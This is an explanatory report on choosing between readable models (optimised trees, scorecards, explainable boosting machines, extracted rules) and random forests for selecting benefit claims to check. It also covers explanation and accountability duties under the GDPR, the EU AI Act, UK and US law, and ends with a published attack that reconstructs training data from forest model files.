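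Breiman recognized that tree ensembles are hard to interpret. Biostatisticians had told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression, which adds up a weighted value for each variable and converts the sum into a probability. They said doctors could not interpret fifty trees and would choose interpretability over accuracy.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the Rashomon effect but draws the opposite conclusion. If many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. Her argument has four steps.

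1. In many problems the outcomes are noisy.
2. Noise makes complex models predict new cases worse, so the analyst has to move to a simpler class of models. Within that class, a larger share of the models now look about equally good.
3. Picture every model as a point, with similar models close together. If the good models fill a large enough region, the region contains whole balls, each made up of one model and all its near neighbours.
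4. If every complex model has a simple model close to it, each ball contains a simple model, and that model is good too.

A curve with many small waves has a smoother curve running through the middle of it. If both fit the data about equally well, the analyst can use the smoother one.

Rudin also objects to the B that Breiman gave trees, because he was grading trees grown by CART's greedy search. CART may miss a more accurate tree of the same size, and a computer in 1984 could not have searched for it. She considers his other simple models, which were linear, too simple. A linear formula has to change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, but the real risk falls and then levels off.

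Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and commented on Breiman's paper when it came out. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception. Rudin had a similar experience when she predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York. Boosting was no better than logistic regression, and because the power company's engineers could read the regression, they helped her team find faults in the data.

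### Where the argument may fail

The argument requires enough noise in the data and a simple class of models that can closely imitate the complex one. Without noise, the first step fails, as in Rudin's example of image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and complex neural networks have clearly outperformed simpler models. Benefit claims are noisier than such images, but an office cannot calculate from the theory whether they are noisy enough.

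The second condition can fail even when outcomes are noisy, and it depends on which simple models the analyst tries. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores for several methods on seven data sets, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every outcome class equal weight. On three of them, logistic regression scored between 0.22 and 0.48, while boosted trees scored between 0.64 and 0.97. A single decision tree did much better than logistic regression on all three and slightly beat the random forest on two (0.844 against 0.838 and 0.932 against 0.908). On those two, an analyst who tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that a simple model does much worse than a forest. On the third, the tree scored 0.448 against the forest's 0.596. On each of the other four data sets, the better of the two simple models beat the forest or came within 0.03 of it. However, a tree may need so many leaves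 to score this well that nobody can read it.

The argument also leaves open how much less accurate a "close" model is. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which random forests beat the best readable method by less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC on average. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The review calls this gap modest, but a loss near 0.1 would be about a fifth of that range. It also reports a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

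### Optimised trees

An optimised sparse tree is the direct answer to Breiman's B. The program searches for the whole tree that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × (number of leaves),

where λ is the price of a leaf. This resembles the pruning formula, but a pruned tree can only be a cut-back version of whatever the greedy search grew. An optimising program compares complete trees, so it can find two questions that are useless separately and perfect together.

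The search is hard because there are so many possible trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees with up to four levels of questions for only 20 yes/no variables. Programs shorten the search by storing the solution for each group of cases they have already processed and abandoning any partial tree that can no longer lead to the best one. According to *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025), recent programs can typically find the best tree of limited size for real data in seconds.

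Newer programs list all the good trees instead of returning one. With λ = 0.02, each of the office's two one-question trees has a score of 0.30 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.34. If no other single question has a lower score, a list of the best one-question trees contains both, and the office can see that both fit its data equally well.

Arslan and colleagues produce the list in order, best tree first. A tree's score is the sum of the scores of its left and right parts, and lower is better, so the program can combine a sorted list of left parts with a sorted list of right parts. Suppose the two best left parts score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right parts score 0.10 and 0.32. The best tree scores 0.20. The second-best scores either 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 or 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the program outputs the tree with 0.42 and saves the other for later comparison. The office could stop after a thousand trees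 and look among them for one that treats two groups more equally or leaves out a disputed variable.

Heile and colleagues gain speed by giving up the guarantee of a complete list. Before exploring a split, their program quickly completes the tree on both sides and drops the split if the resulting tree scores too poorly. On a data set with 5,000 cases and 472 yes/no variables, the program took 35 seconds, compared with more than 34 hours for the exact method. On the data sets where they could check, the program found on average more than 98% of the good trees.

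These programs need yes/no variables, so somebody has to turn age into questions such as "35 or younger?", which brings back the arbitrary thresholds. The usual objective also works poorly for rare outcomes. If 4% of claims contain errors, a tree with no splits misclassifies 4% and scores 0.06 at λ = 0.02, where lower is better. In a tree with one split, the two leaves alone add 0.04, so it scores better only if it misclassifies less than 2%. Hardly any single question can do that, so the program returns a tree that never selects anyone. The office would have to lower λ, or give missed errors more weight than unnecessary checks.

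A long list of good trees gives an authority more room to choose one for the wrong reasons. For example, it could choose a tree that uses a proxy to hide the influence of a sensitive variable. The authority should write down its criteria for choosing before it sees the list.

Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, adapt optimised trees to deciding whom to check first. Their trees classify the riskiest cases near the root. Along any path, each leaf that branches off must have a lower risk than the ones above it. In their experiments, these trees needed fewer questions to identify high-risk cases than other readable models did, with similar or better accuracy. With such a tree, the office's reasons for checking someone would be shorter than its reasons for not checking them.

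### Scorecards and explainable boosting machines

A scorecard gives points for each fact and adds them up. The office might give two points for more than 9.5 months without contact, two for a missing payslip and one for being 35 or younger, and check everyone with at least three points. Staff can work out the score on paper. Rudin reports that scorecards match complex models in many applications if a program optimises the points properly.

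An explainable boosting machine (EBM) allows a whole curve where a scorecard has a few steps. It calculates

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(months since contact) + … + some terms for pairs,

where p is the chance of an error, b is a constant and each f is a curve. The program fits the curves by boosting, but each small tree may use only one variable, and the variables take turns. Adding up all the trees that use age gives the curve for age. The program then looks for pairs of variables that matter in combination and adds a two-way table for each.

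Suppose b is −1.39, which corresponds to a 20% chance. The 30-year-old gets +0.40 for age, +0.60 for a year without contact and −0.10 for a complete set of payslips. The total is −0.49, which gives a score of 0.38. If the claimant is really 50 and the curve gives −0.20 at that age, the total is −1.09 and the score is 0.25. The office can read this off the plotted curves without choosing a comparison population, because the curves are the model. Near-duplicate inputs such as contact and login would still split their effect between two curves.

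*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, dominated the ranking, and the ranking was largely predictable from the characteristics of the data. For classification, which is the office's problem, the ranking was not predictable in this way. Methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train.

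### The Ministry of Justice study

The UK Ministry of Justice compared readable and unreadable models on a public data set. In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) studied 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015. They left out people who had died, been deported or spent at least 90% of the next nine years in custody. The outcome was a conviction for serious non-sexual violence, including homicide, in those nine years. The rate was 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women.

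The researchers assembled more than 1,500 variables from probation, prison and police records and cut them to 142, then to 40 for the main comparison. They used 70% of the people for training, 15% for validation and 15% for a final test, and built separate models for men and women. An initial search narrowed the types of model to logistic regression, an EBM and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, so the final comparison does not include a random forest.

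They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to commit the offence, and recall is the share of future offenders whom the model flags. The curve shows the precision at each level of recall as the cut-off for flagging people changes. A model that ranks people at random has an area equal to the share of offenders, which is 0.045 for men here.

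| Model for men, 40 variables | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.137 ± 0.003 |
| EBM | 0.139 ± 0.002 |
| Boosted trees | 0.140 ± 0.002 |

These figures come from five-fold cross-validation. The error ranges overlap, but some fifths of the data may be harder for every model, so the researchers compared the EBM and logistic regression within each fifth. The EBM did significantly better in a paired t-test (t = 5.24, p = 0.003) and in a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences (p = 0.03). With five folds, 0.03 is the lowest p-value a one-sided Wilcoxon test can give, so the EBM must have done better in all five. The t-test somewhat overstates the significance because the five training sets share most of their people. A common correction reduces t to about 3.5, which is still significant. The researchers found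 no significant evidence that boosted trees beat the EBM.

The difference was statistically significant but small. Logistic regression scored 0.002 lower than the EBM and 0.003 lower than boosted trees. Removing the prison records lowered the EBM's score from 0.139 to 0.133, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. All three models beat the ministry's existing tool, which is also a logistic regression. Rudin would expect models to perform this similarly when the outcome is noisy.

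None of the models predicted well in absolute terms. The next table shows the EBMs with a cut-off matched to the existing tool. The last row is calculated from the share of offenders.

| EBM with 40 variables | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Precision, data used for training | 20.0% | 8.9% |
| Precision, test data | 18.0% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy, test data | 93.5% | 94.7% |
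| Accuracy of predicting that nobody offends | 95.5% | 98.1% |

On the test data, more than four out of five flagged men had no conviction for serious violence in the nine years. For women, Setchi and colleagues describe the precision as roughly 1 in 15, but the test figure is 1 in 22. That figure is very uncertain because the test set contained only about 70 women with such a conviction. The accuracy figures are unimpressive when compared with the last row.

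Setchi and colleagues recommended that the ministry consider EBMs for its future tools because they scored nearly as well as the best model and people can inspect them. Analysts can plot each variable's contribution and change a curve that contradicts what practitioners know. An EBM also divides credit between correlated variables and finds pairs that matter in combination, which an analyst using logistic regression has to add by hand. These advantages have more to do with convenience and scrutiny than accuracy. The study was a research project rather than a tool in use, and it did not test whether probation officers could follow 40 curves.

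It also shows that restricting a model to inputs that are easy to calculate can make its predictions less accurate, whatever the type of model. The ministry's existing tools use only criminal-history counts that staff can do by mental arithmetic. Variables that weighted past offences by recency and severity predicted better. An EBM with such variables still has readable curves, but an officer can no longer check the inputs in their head.

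### Ten rules from 32,000

Survey data on household income gives a less favorable result for simple models. Liu and colleagues used the 2022 US General Social Survey, with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. They measured R², the share of the variation in income that a model predicts, on people left out of the training data.

| Model | Number of rules | R² on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| One small tree | 4 | 0.28 |
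| 500 boosted trees | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| Rules extracted from the boosted trees | 10 | 0.50 |

A rule is the path to one leaf. Each boosted tree has six levels of questions and up to 64 leaves, so 500 trees give up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules. The small tree explains about half as much as the ensemble, so Breiman's B for prediction seems fair. But the ten extracted rules close about four-fifths of the gap between the two. The comparison slightly favors the rules, since a tree with ten leaves would probably have done better than one with four.

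The extraction treats every group in every tree as a candidate rule, including the groups above the leaves. For a candidate r, let m_r(x) be the average outcome in the group if case x belongs to it, and 0 otherwise. The program then chooses weights w_r that minimise

½ × Σ (yᵢ − Σ w_r × m_r(xᵢ))² + (1/2γ) × Σ w_r²,

where yᵢ is the real outcome of case i minus the overall average, and at most K of the weights may differ from zero. The second term discourages extreme weights, and γ sets how strongly. If the program picks a group, it may not also pick a group further down the same path. Because a rule can stop at any level, the program can shorten a path of six conditions to one or two where the rest add little.

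Earlier methods were less flexible. ISLE (2003) selected whole trees with the lasso, a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. RuleFit (2008) applied the lasso to single rules, and Node Harvest (2010) used a related technique. FIRE (2023) improved the selection but did not shorten the rules. ForestPrune (2023) could cut trees back but not remove single rules.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with most of these on 25 data sets with numerical outcomes, allowing between 10 and 25 rules. Their method's R² was about 8% higher than FIRE's for ensembles with three levels of questions and about 50% higher for those with seven levels, where FIRE's rules were long. With ten rules, its R² was typically about 10% lower than the full ensemble's.

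They also predicted how long 21,023 patients would stay in intensive care. A single tree had an R² of 0.21, boosted trees 0.32 and ten extracted rules 0.31. The rules fit on a scorecard. One rule adds 2.93 days to the predicted stay for ventilated patients with at least nine different diagnoses and at least ten recorded measurements of breath volume. Another subtracts 1.82 days if the highest pressure in the lungs stayed below a threshold.

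Four of the scorecard's ten rules use the number of different diagnoses, although the study describes its data as coming from the first 24 hours. If the count comes from billing codes, which hospitals assign at the end of a stay, the model is using information that wasn't yet available. A doctor who reads the scorecard can notice these rules and ask where the count comes from, but they would be easy to miss in a thousand trees.

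The results do not carry over directly to the office, because the experiments used boosted trees rather than forests and predicted numbers rather than yes/no outcomes. Vu and Watson found in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (2026) that rule extraction methods generally favour interpretability over predictive performance. Ten overlapping rules are also harder to follow than a tree with ten leaves, because several of the rules can apply to the same person.

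### Imitating a forest or replacing it

A small model can also summarize a forest that stays in use. In distillation, the analyst trains the small model on the forest's predictions instead of the real outcomes. The forest can label as many artificial cases as the analyst likes, which makes the small model steadier. An exact copy is usually impractical. Vu and Watson note that finding the smallest tree that reproduces a large forest perfectly is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist.

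A small tree that imperfectly copies a forest is a poor basis for letters to claimants. Suppose the forest decides 10,000 claims and the tree gives the same answer for 95% of them. In the other 500 cases, the tree's answer differs from the forest's decision, so the office has no true reason to offer those people. Even where the two agree, they may reach the same answer in different ways. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) therefore separately measures how far a summary's predictions differ from the forest's, how well the summary predicts the real outcomes, and whether it uses the same variables as the forest's trees.

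A tree trained to copy the forest can be more or less accurate than the forest, even if the two usually agree. If the forest is right about 80% of claims and the tree agrees with it on 95%, the tree's accuracy is between 75% and 85%. Exactly one of them is right about each claim in the other 5%, and it could be the forest every time or the tree every time.

If the tree is accurate enough, the office can use it instead of the forest to make decisions, and the reason in the letter will be the real reason. Liu and colleagues' rules suit this use because the program fits their weights to real outcomes. In their tests, these rules also predicted better than distilled trees of the same size. If the tree is not accurate enough, it is missing whatever makes the forest better, so it can't be used to explain that part either.

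### A protocol for the comparison

Published studies will rarely show whether a readable model would do as well for a particular authority. Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, worked on a problem very close to the office's, with 16 years of US audit data. Boosted trees beat every deep learning model they tried. But they compared only tree ensembles and deep learning, so their results don't show whether a scorecard would have done as well.

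The office can run its own comparison in seven steps.

1. Choose the measure before building anything. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, point out that if 3% of transactions are fraudulent, a program that flags none of them is 97% accurate. They also stress that investigators can handle only so many alerts. If the office can check 10% of claims, it should count the faulty claims among the 10% that each model ranks highest.
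2. Decide how much performance a readable model may lose. The office might accept 10 fewer faulty claims found per 200 checks. If it sets this margin after seeing the results, it can justify either model.
3. Include several kinds of readable model: logistic regression, a scorecard, an optimised tree, an EBM and a set of extracted rules. Compare them with a forest, boosted trees and the rule that staff use now. Every model should get the same variables and a similar effort at tuning, because a carefully tuned forest will beat a neglected tree for the wrong reason.
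4. Tune with nested cross-validation, as *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) does. An outer loop sets aside one part of the data for scoring, and an inner loop chooses the settings using only the rest. Rule extraction and the selection of variables belong inside the loop too. All of a person's claims must stay in the same part.
5. Pick one readable model and one ensemble from these results, and compare the two once on randomly checked claims from a later year.
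6. Ask staff to use the readable model. Give them 20 files, see whether they can work out the scores, and plant a wrong birth date in a few files to see whether they notice. A model that staff cannot follow has lost its advantage, however few rules it has.
7. Measure the self-consistency of both models, since a readable model can be as arbitrary as any other.

The comparison in step 5 should be paired, because two good models will mostly select the same claims. Suppose the office has 2,000 randomly checked claims from the later year, and each model selects 200.

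| Claims selected (invented example) | Number | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| By both models | 150 | 78 |
| Only by the forest | 50 | 18 |
| Only by the EBM | 50 | 14 |

The forest's selection contains 96 faulty claims and the EBM's contains 92. They share 78, so the difference of 4 comes from the 18 that only the forest selected and the 14 that only the EBM selected. Its standard error is roughly √(18 + 14) = 5.7, which gives a 95% interval from 7 in the EBM's favour to 15 in the forest's. The difference is not significant, but the office cannot conclude that the EBM is good enough, because the interval extends past its margin of 10 in the forest's favour. With four times as many claims and the same proportions, the interval per 200 checks would run from about 2 in the EBM's favour to just under 10 in the forest's, so the EBM would pass.

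If the office tests several readable models against the forest in this last step, it must allow for the extra chances of a lucky result. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* handles this with the Holm correction. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. That paper treats each of 40 data sets as one observation, but an office has only one data set, so it should calculate uncertainty across people, as in the example, rather than across folds.

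When the readable model fails the test, the office can look for the reason among the claims that only the forest selected. If many of the 18 faulty ones come from young claimants with irregular earnings, the office can add a pairwise term for age and earnings irregularity to the EBM and repeat the comparison on claims that neither model has seen.

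## What a public authority must explain and disclose

If no readable model came close enough in the comparison and the office puts the forest into use, it has to answer for how it selects people. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, and another can ask questions, pass judgement and bring about consequences. A web page describing the forest doesn't meet this definition, because a claimant can't use it to get a mistaken check called off, as they could through an appeal or a court case.

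### Who asks, and for what

| Who asks | What they need | What the office can supply from a forest |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Which facts the office used, whether they are right, and what would have changed the outcome | The input record, a counterfactual, and a new score after any correction |
| The caseworker | What to look for in the file, and how far to trust the score | The observed error rate for similar scores, but little about what is wrong with the claim |
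| A court | Proof of how the office treated this person, perhaps years later | The stored forest and inputs, which reproduce the score, and an expert who can explain them |
| An auditor | Whether the forest works and treats groups lawfully | Full access to the model, the data and the test results |
| The public | Whether the office should use such a tool at all | Its purpose, variables, cut-off, error rates and number of people checked |

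A claimant's question about a wrong fact is easy to answer. If a clerk mistyped the year of birth, staff can correct it and run the file through the same 500 trees, which takes seconds and needs no explanation method.

The caseworker gets much less information, because the forest was trained on which past claims contained errors, not on what the errors were. A high score therefore doesn't show where in the file to look. The claimant's youth and a long period without contact may have raised the score, but neither is an error in the claim. The office should also give the caseworker observed error rates, because the raw scores may be badly calibrated.

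The public needs figures about a tree ensemble more than it needs to see the individual trees. UK government departments already publish some of these figures under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a shared form for describing what a tool does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it.

### What counts as an explanation

In the European Union, the claimant's main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. When such a decision is made, Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

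The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A court in Vienna had to decide what else the agency had to tell her. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

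The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. The agency must explain even a complex procedure, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

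An office that uses a random forest therefore cannot just send the claimant its 500 trees, or refuse to explain them because there are too many. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The office could list the facts it used and add a counterfactual with the scores: "Your claim scored 0.40, and we check claims above 0.30. With recent contact, it would have scored 0.20." The Court left national judges to decide whether such an account is enough, so the office cannot assume that it always will be.

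The words "actually applied" are a reason not to explain the forest with a small tree trained to imitate it. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result as well as the one it had sent to the customer.

The judgment concerned a private company, and public offices have slightly different duties. The GDPR itself guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision only where the decision is based on a contract or consent. A benefit office would normally rely on a law that authorises its automated decisions, and that law has to provide the safeguards. The right to information in Article 15(1)(h) applies in either case, unless a law validly restricts it.

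### Decisions and selections for a check

The office's forest selects claims but does not refuse anyone a benefit. Staff check the selected claims and then decide what to do. Whether the GDPR right applies depends on whether the selection itself counts as a decision and on how much it affects the claimant.

Having a person make the final decision does not always avoid Article 22. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court's 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The benefit office differs in using its own score, but a caseworker who refuses nearly every claim with a high score is in much the same position as a lender who follows the agency's score.

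The table shows how these rules and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act apply to four ways of using the same forest. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and courts could disagree with the uncertain ones.

| Use of the score | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check the file while payments continue | Doubtful, because the effect may be too small | Doubtful for the same reason |
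| Payments stop automatically until the check is over | Probably | Only for anything the GDPR does not cover |
| A caseworker sees the score and refuses the claim | If the caseworker draws strongly on the score | If the refusal is based on the score |
| The program refuses every claim above the cut-off | Yes | Only for anything the GDPR does not cover |

An office can therefore reduce the harm from a wrong selection by continuing to pay claimants during the check. It should still tell claimants why it selected them, because having to find three years of payslips is a burden, however the law classifies it.

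### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes based on a model's output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text, which entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give the explanation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines the deployer as whoever uses the system under their own authority. So the office has to explain the forest even if it bought the forest from a company.

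The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include an example that closely matches the office's forest: a system that looks for irregularities, inaccuracies or signs of fraud in benefit applications and flags some for investigation. The Commission regards this system as high-risk even though a human takes over after the flag, because flagging can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A system that only recommends which member of staff should assess an application is not high-risk. The Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, but has no such exemption for benefits.

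According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, these guidelines will remain non-binding even in their final form, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus didn't change its start date, which a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had given as 2 August 2026. Formally, the right already applies. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification rules among those that start in December 2027. Claimants therefore probably cannot rely on Article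 86 until then, though the text does not say so explicitly.

Some claimants may have to wait longer for the Act to apply. If the office puts its forest into service before December 2027, the Act covers the forest only after a significant change in its design, or in any case by 2 August 2030. Planned yearly retraining with the same settings probably isn't such a change, but using the scores to cut benefits automatically probably is. The GDPR applies throughout, though it may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the EU institutions were still negotiating separate amendments to it when the Omnibus came into force.

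Opinions differ on how much Article 86 will add. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect because it applies only to high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. Article 86 is valuable to the office mainly because it covers decisions in which a caseworker has real influence, which Article 22 does not.

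To find out whether a forest uses first language as a stand-in for ethnic origin, an auditor needs data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally protects from such use. One change in the Omnibus already helps auditors by extending an exception for detecting and correcting bias to organisations that use AI systems, under strict conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the change does not oblige anyone to test for bias.

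### Duties in the UK and the US

English law has no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Doody* (1993), but held that fairness can require reasons, as it did for the prisoners serving life sentences in that case. Many statutes also require reasons. In *South Buckinghamshire v Porter* (2004), the same court held that reasons can be brief but must let the reader understand why the authority decided the main disputed points as it did.

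Under this standard, a score cannot be the reason for refusing a benefit. If a check finds undeclared earnings, the earnings are the reason, and they would justify the refusal equally well without the forest. A caseworker who can't justify a refusal without mentioning the score has found no grounds for it.

English law can also require a public authority to test software for bias. Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, and the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the force had not done enough to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not relieve the force of its equality duty. A benefit office that buys a random forest should therefore insist on access to the data it needs to run such tests.

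The US Constitution forbids the state to take a person's property without due process of law. Courts treat some public jobs as property for this purpose, and the Supreme Court extended similar protection to welfare benefits in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Houston school district rated teachers with a secret statistical model of their pupils' test results and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Even the union's expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having seen far more of the computer code than any teacher could.

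The district had also said it couldn't correct just one teacher's score. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's rating. A forest has the same problem when the error is in the training data, as with the 29-year-old's wrongly recorded claim. But if the error is in the claimant's own inputs, the office can correct it without changing anyone else's score.

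The judge rejected the teachers' other main constitutional claims, including the argument that the model was too unreliable for the district to use rationally. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The case is therefore a precedent against using scores that nobody can check, but not against using complicated models.

### The ALGO-CARE questions

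A checklist can help an authority prepare for such challenges before it uses a model. Marion Oswald, Jamie Grace, Sheena Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes proposed one for UK police in 2018, after studying the random forest in Durham. Urwin worked for the Durham force, and Barnes had helped to build the forest. The checklist is called ALGO-CARE, after the first letters of its eight headings.

| Heading | What the police should ask (paraphrased) | What this means for a forest |
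|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep real discretion? | Record how often staff depart from the score |
| Lawful | What is the purpose, and is the intrusion into privacy necessary and proportionate? | Justify each variable, however much accuracy it adds |
| Granularity | Is the model detailed enough for decisions about individuals? | Look for variables, such as postcode, that lump very different people together |
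| Ownership | Who owns the model and data, and can the force inspect and change them? | Get the model file and training code in the contract |
| Challengeable | How do people learn about the tool, and who audits it? | Tell people about the score and rescore them after corrections |
| Accuracy | Can the force keep testing the model and justify both kinds of error? | Check some low-scoring cases at random |
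| Responsible | Is the use fair and in the public interest? | Publish error rates by group, and have a named official defend them |
| Explainable | Can the force explain the rules and the effect of each factor? | Have an expert who can explain the forest in court |

The last question is hard to answer for a forest because a factor's effect can depend on the rest of the case. In the earlier example, age mattered more for a claimant who had been silent for a long time. To answer honestly, the authority must give either a range of effects or an example that states the other facts in the file.

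ALGO-CARE also has no pass mark. A force could answer every question, find that its algorithm's error rates are poor, and use it anyway. Completing the checklist gives the explanations that accountability requires, but someone other than the force must have the power to reject them.

### Records that make a forest answerable

Suppose a claimant appeals 18 months after a check, and the office has retrained its forest twice since then. The current forest gives the claimant a score of 0.26, below the cut-off. That score doesn't show whether the original one was correct, and if the office has overwritten the old forest, nobody can find out. To answer the appeal, the office needs the following records.

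- A frozen copy of the training data, with its date and a list of later corrections.
- The training code, the version of the software library and the seed. The same seed can produce different trees under another version.
- The model file itself, with a checksum, which is a short code that reveals any later change to the file.
- The settings, along with the alternatives that the office tested and rejected, including readable models.
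- The cut-off, who chose it, when and why.
- For each claim, the inputs as they stood on the day, the score, the forest's version and the explanation that the office sent.
- What the caseworker decided, with a reason whenever they overrode the score.
- The results of every later test, including bad ones.

A named person has to take responsibility for the cut-off because the forest cannot determine it. In the earlier calibration example with 1,000 claims, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the number of checks from 300 to 600. The office would find 78 more faulty claims but also check 222 more people whose claims were clean. How many needless checks are justified to find one more faulty claim is a policy decision. Having only enough inspectors for 300 checks is a good reason to record, and it lets critics challenge the staffing decision without having to dispute the statistics.

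Records of overrides show whether caseworkers are using their own judgment or just following the score. In the same example, random checks found errors in 44% of claims that scored between 0.5 and 0.8. If caseworkers who can see the scores report errors in 95% of such claims, they are probably deferring to the forest. The office can test this by hiding the score from some caseworkers and comparing how often each group reports errors.

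The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short for this appeal. Keeping everything forever would conflict with data protection law, so the office should link the retention period to its appeal deadlines and restrict access to the frozen data.

### Reconstructing the training data from a published forest

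If the office published the model file to satisfy everybody at once, it would also disclose information about the people in the training data, because programs store in that file the number of training cases of each class at every split and leaf.

A small example shows how the counts reveal information about individual people. Suppose the office has three past claims and publishes two trees, each with one split and trained on all three claims.

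| Leaf (invented example) | Faulty claims | Clean claims |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: 35 or younger | 1 | 1 |
| Tree 1: older | 0 | 1 |
| Tree 2: silent for over 9.5 months | 1 | 1 |
| Tree 2: more recent contact | 0 | 1 |

The first tree shows that the only faulty claim came from a young person, and the second shows that this person had been silent for a long time. The clean claims are still ambiguous, because the young claimant with a clean claim could have been silent for a long time or in contact recently. A third tree that split on both variables would resolve this ambiguity. Each tree adds constraints, and with enough constraints only one set of people fits.

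Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, turned this reasoning into an attack. They wrote the counts as constraints and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for data satisfying all of them. The attacker needs the complete model file and must know which values each variable can take. The researchers trained forests of up to 100 trees on samples of 100 people from each of three data sets (COMPAS, US census records and credit card customers), with the data converted into 15 to 22 yes/no variables. To measure success, they matched each reconstructed person to a real one and counted the wrong entries.

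Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data, made a large difference to the attack. When every tree used all 100 people, the attack recovered the entire data set without error from the deepest forests. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, this took about 100 to 200 seconds on average. With bagging, the attack still recovered most of the data, but beyond a certain point more trees did not help. Bagging protects the data to some extent because the solver also has to work out how many times each person appears in each tree's resample. On the credit data, the solver found no solution within the time limit in four out of five runs against the largest bagged forests. The averages exclude such failures.

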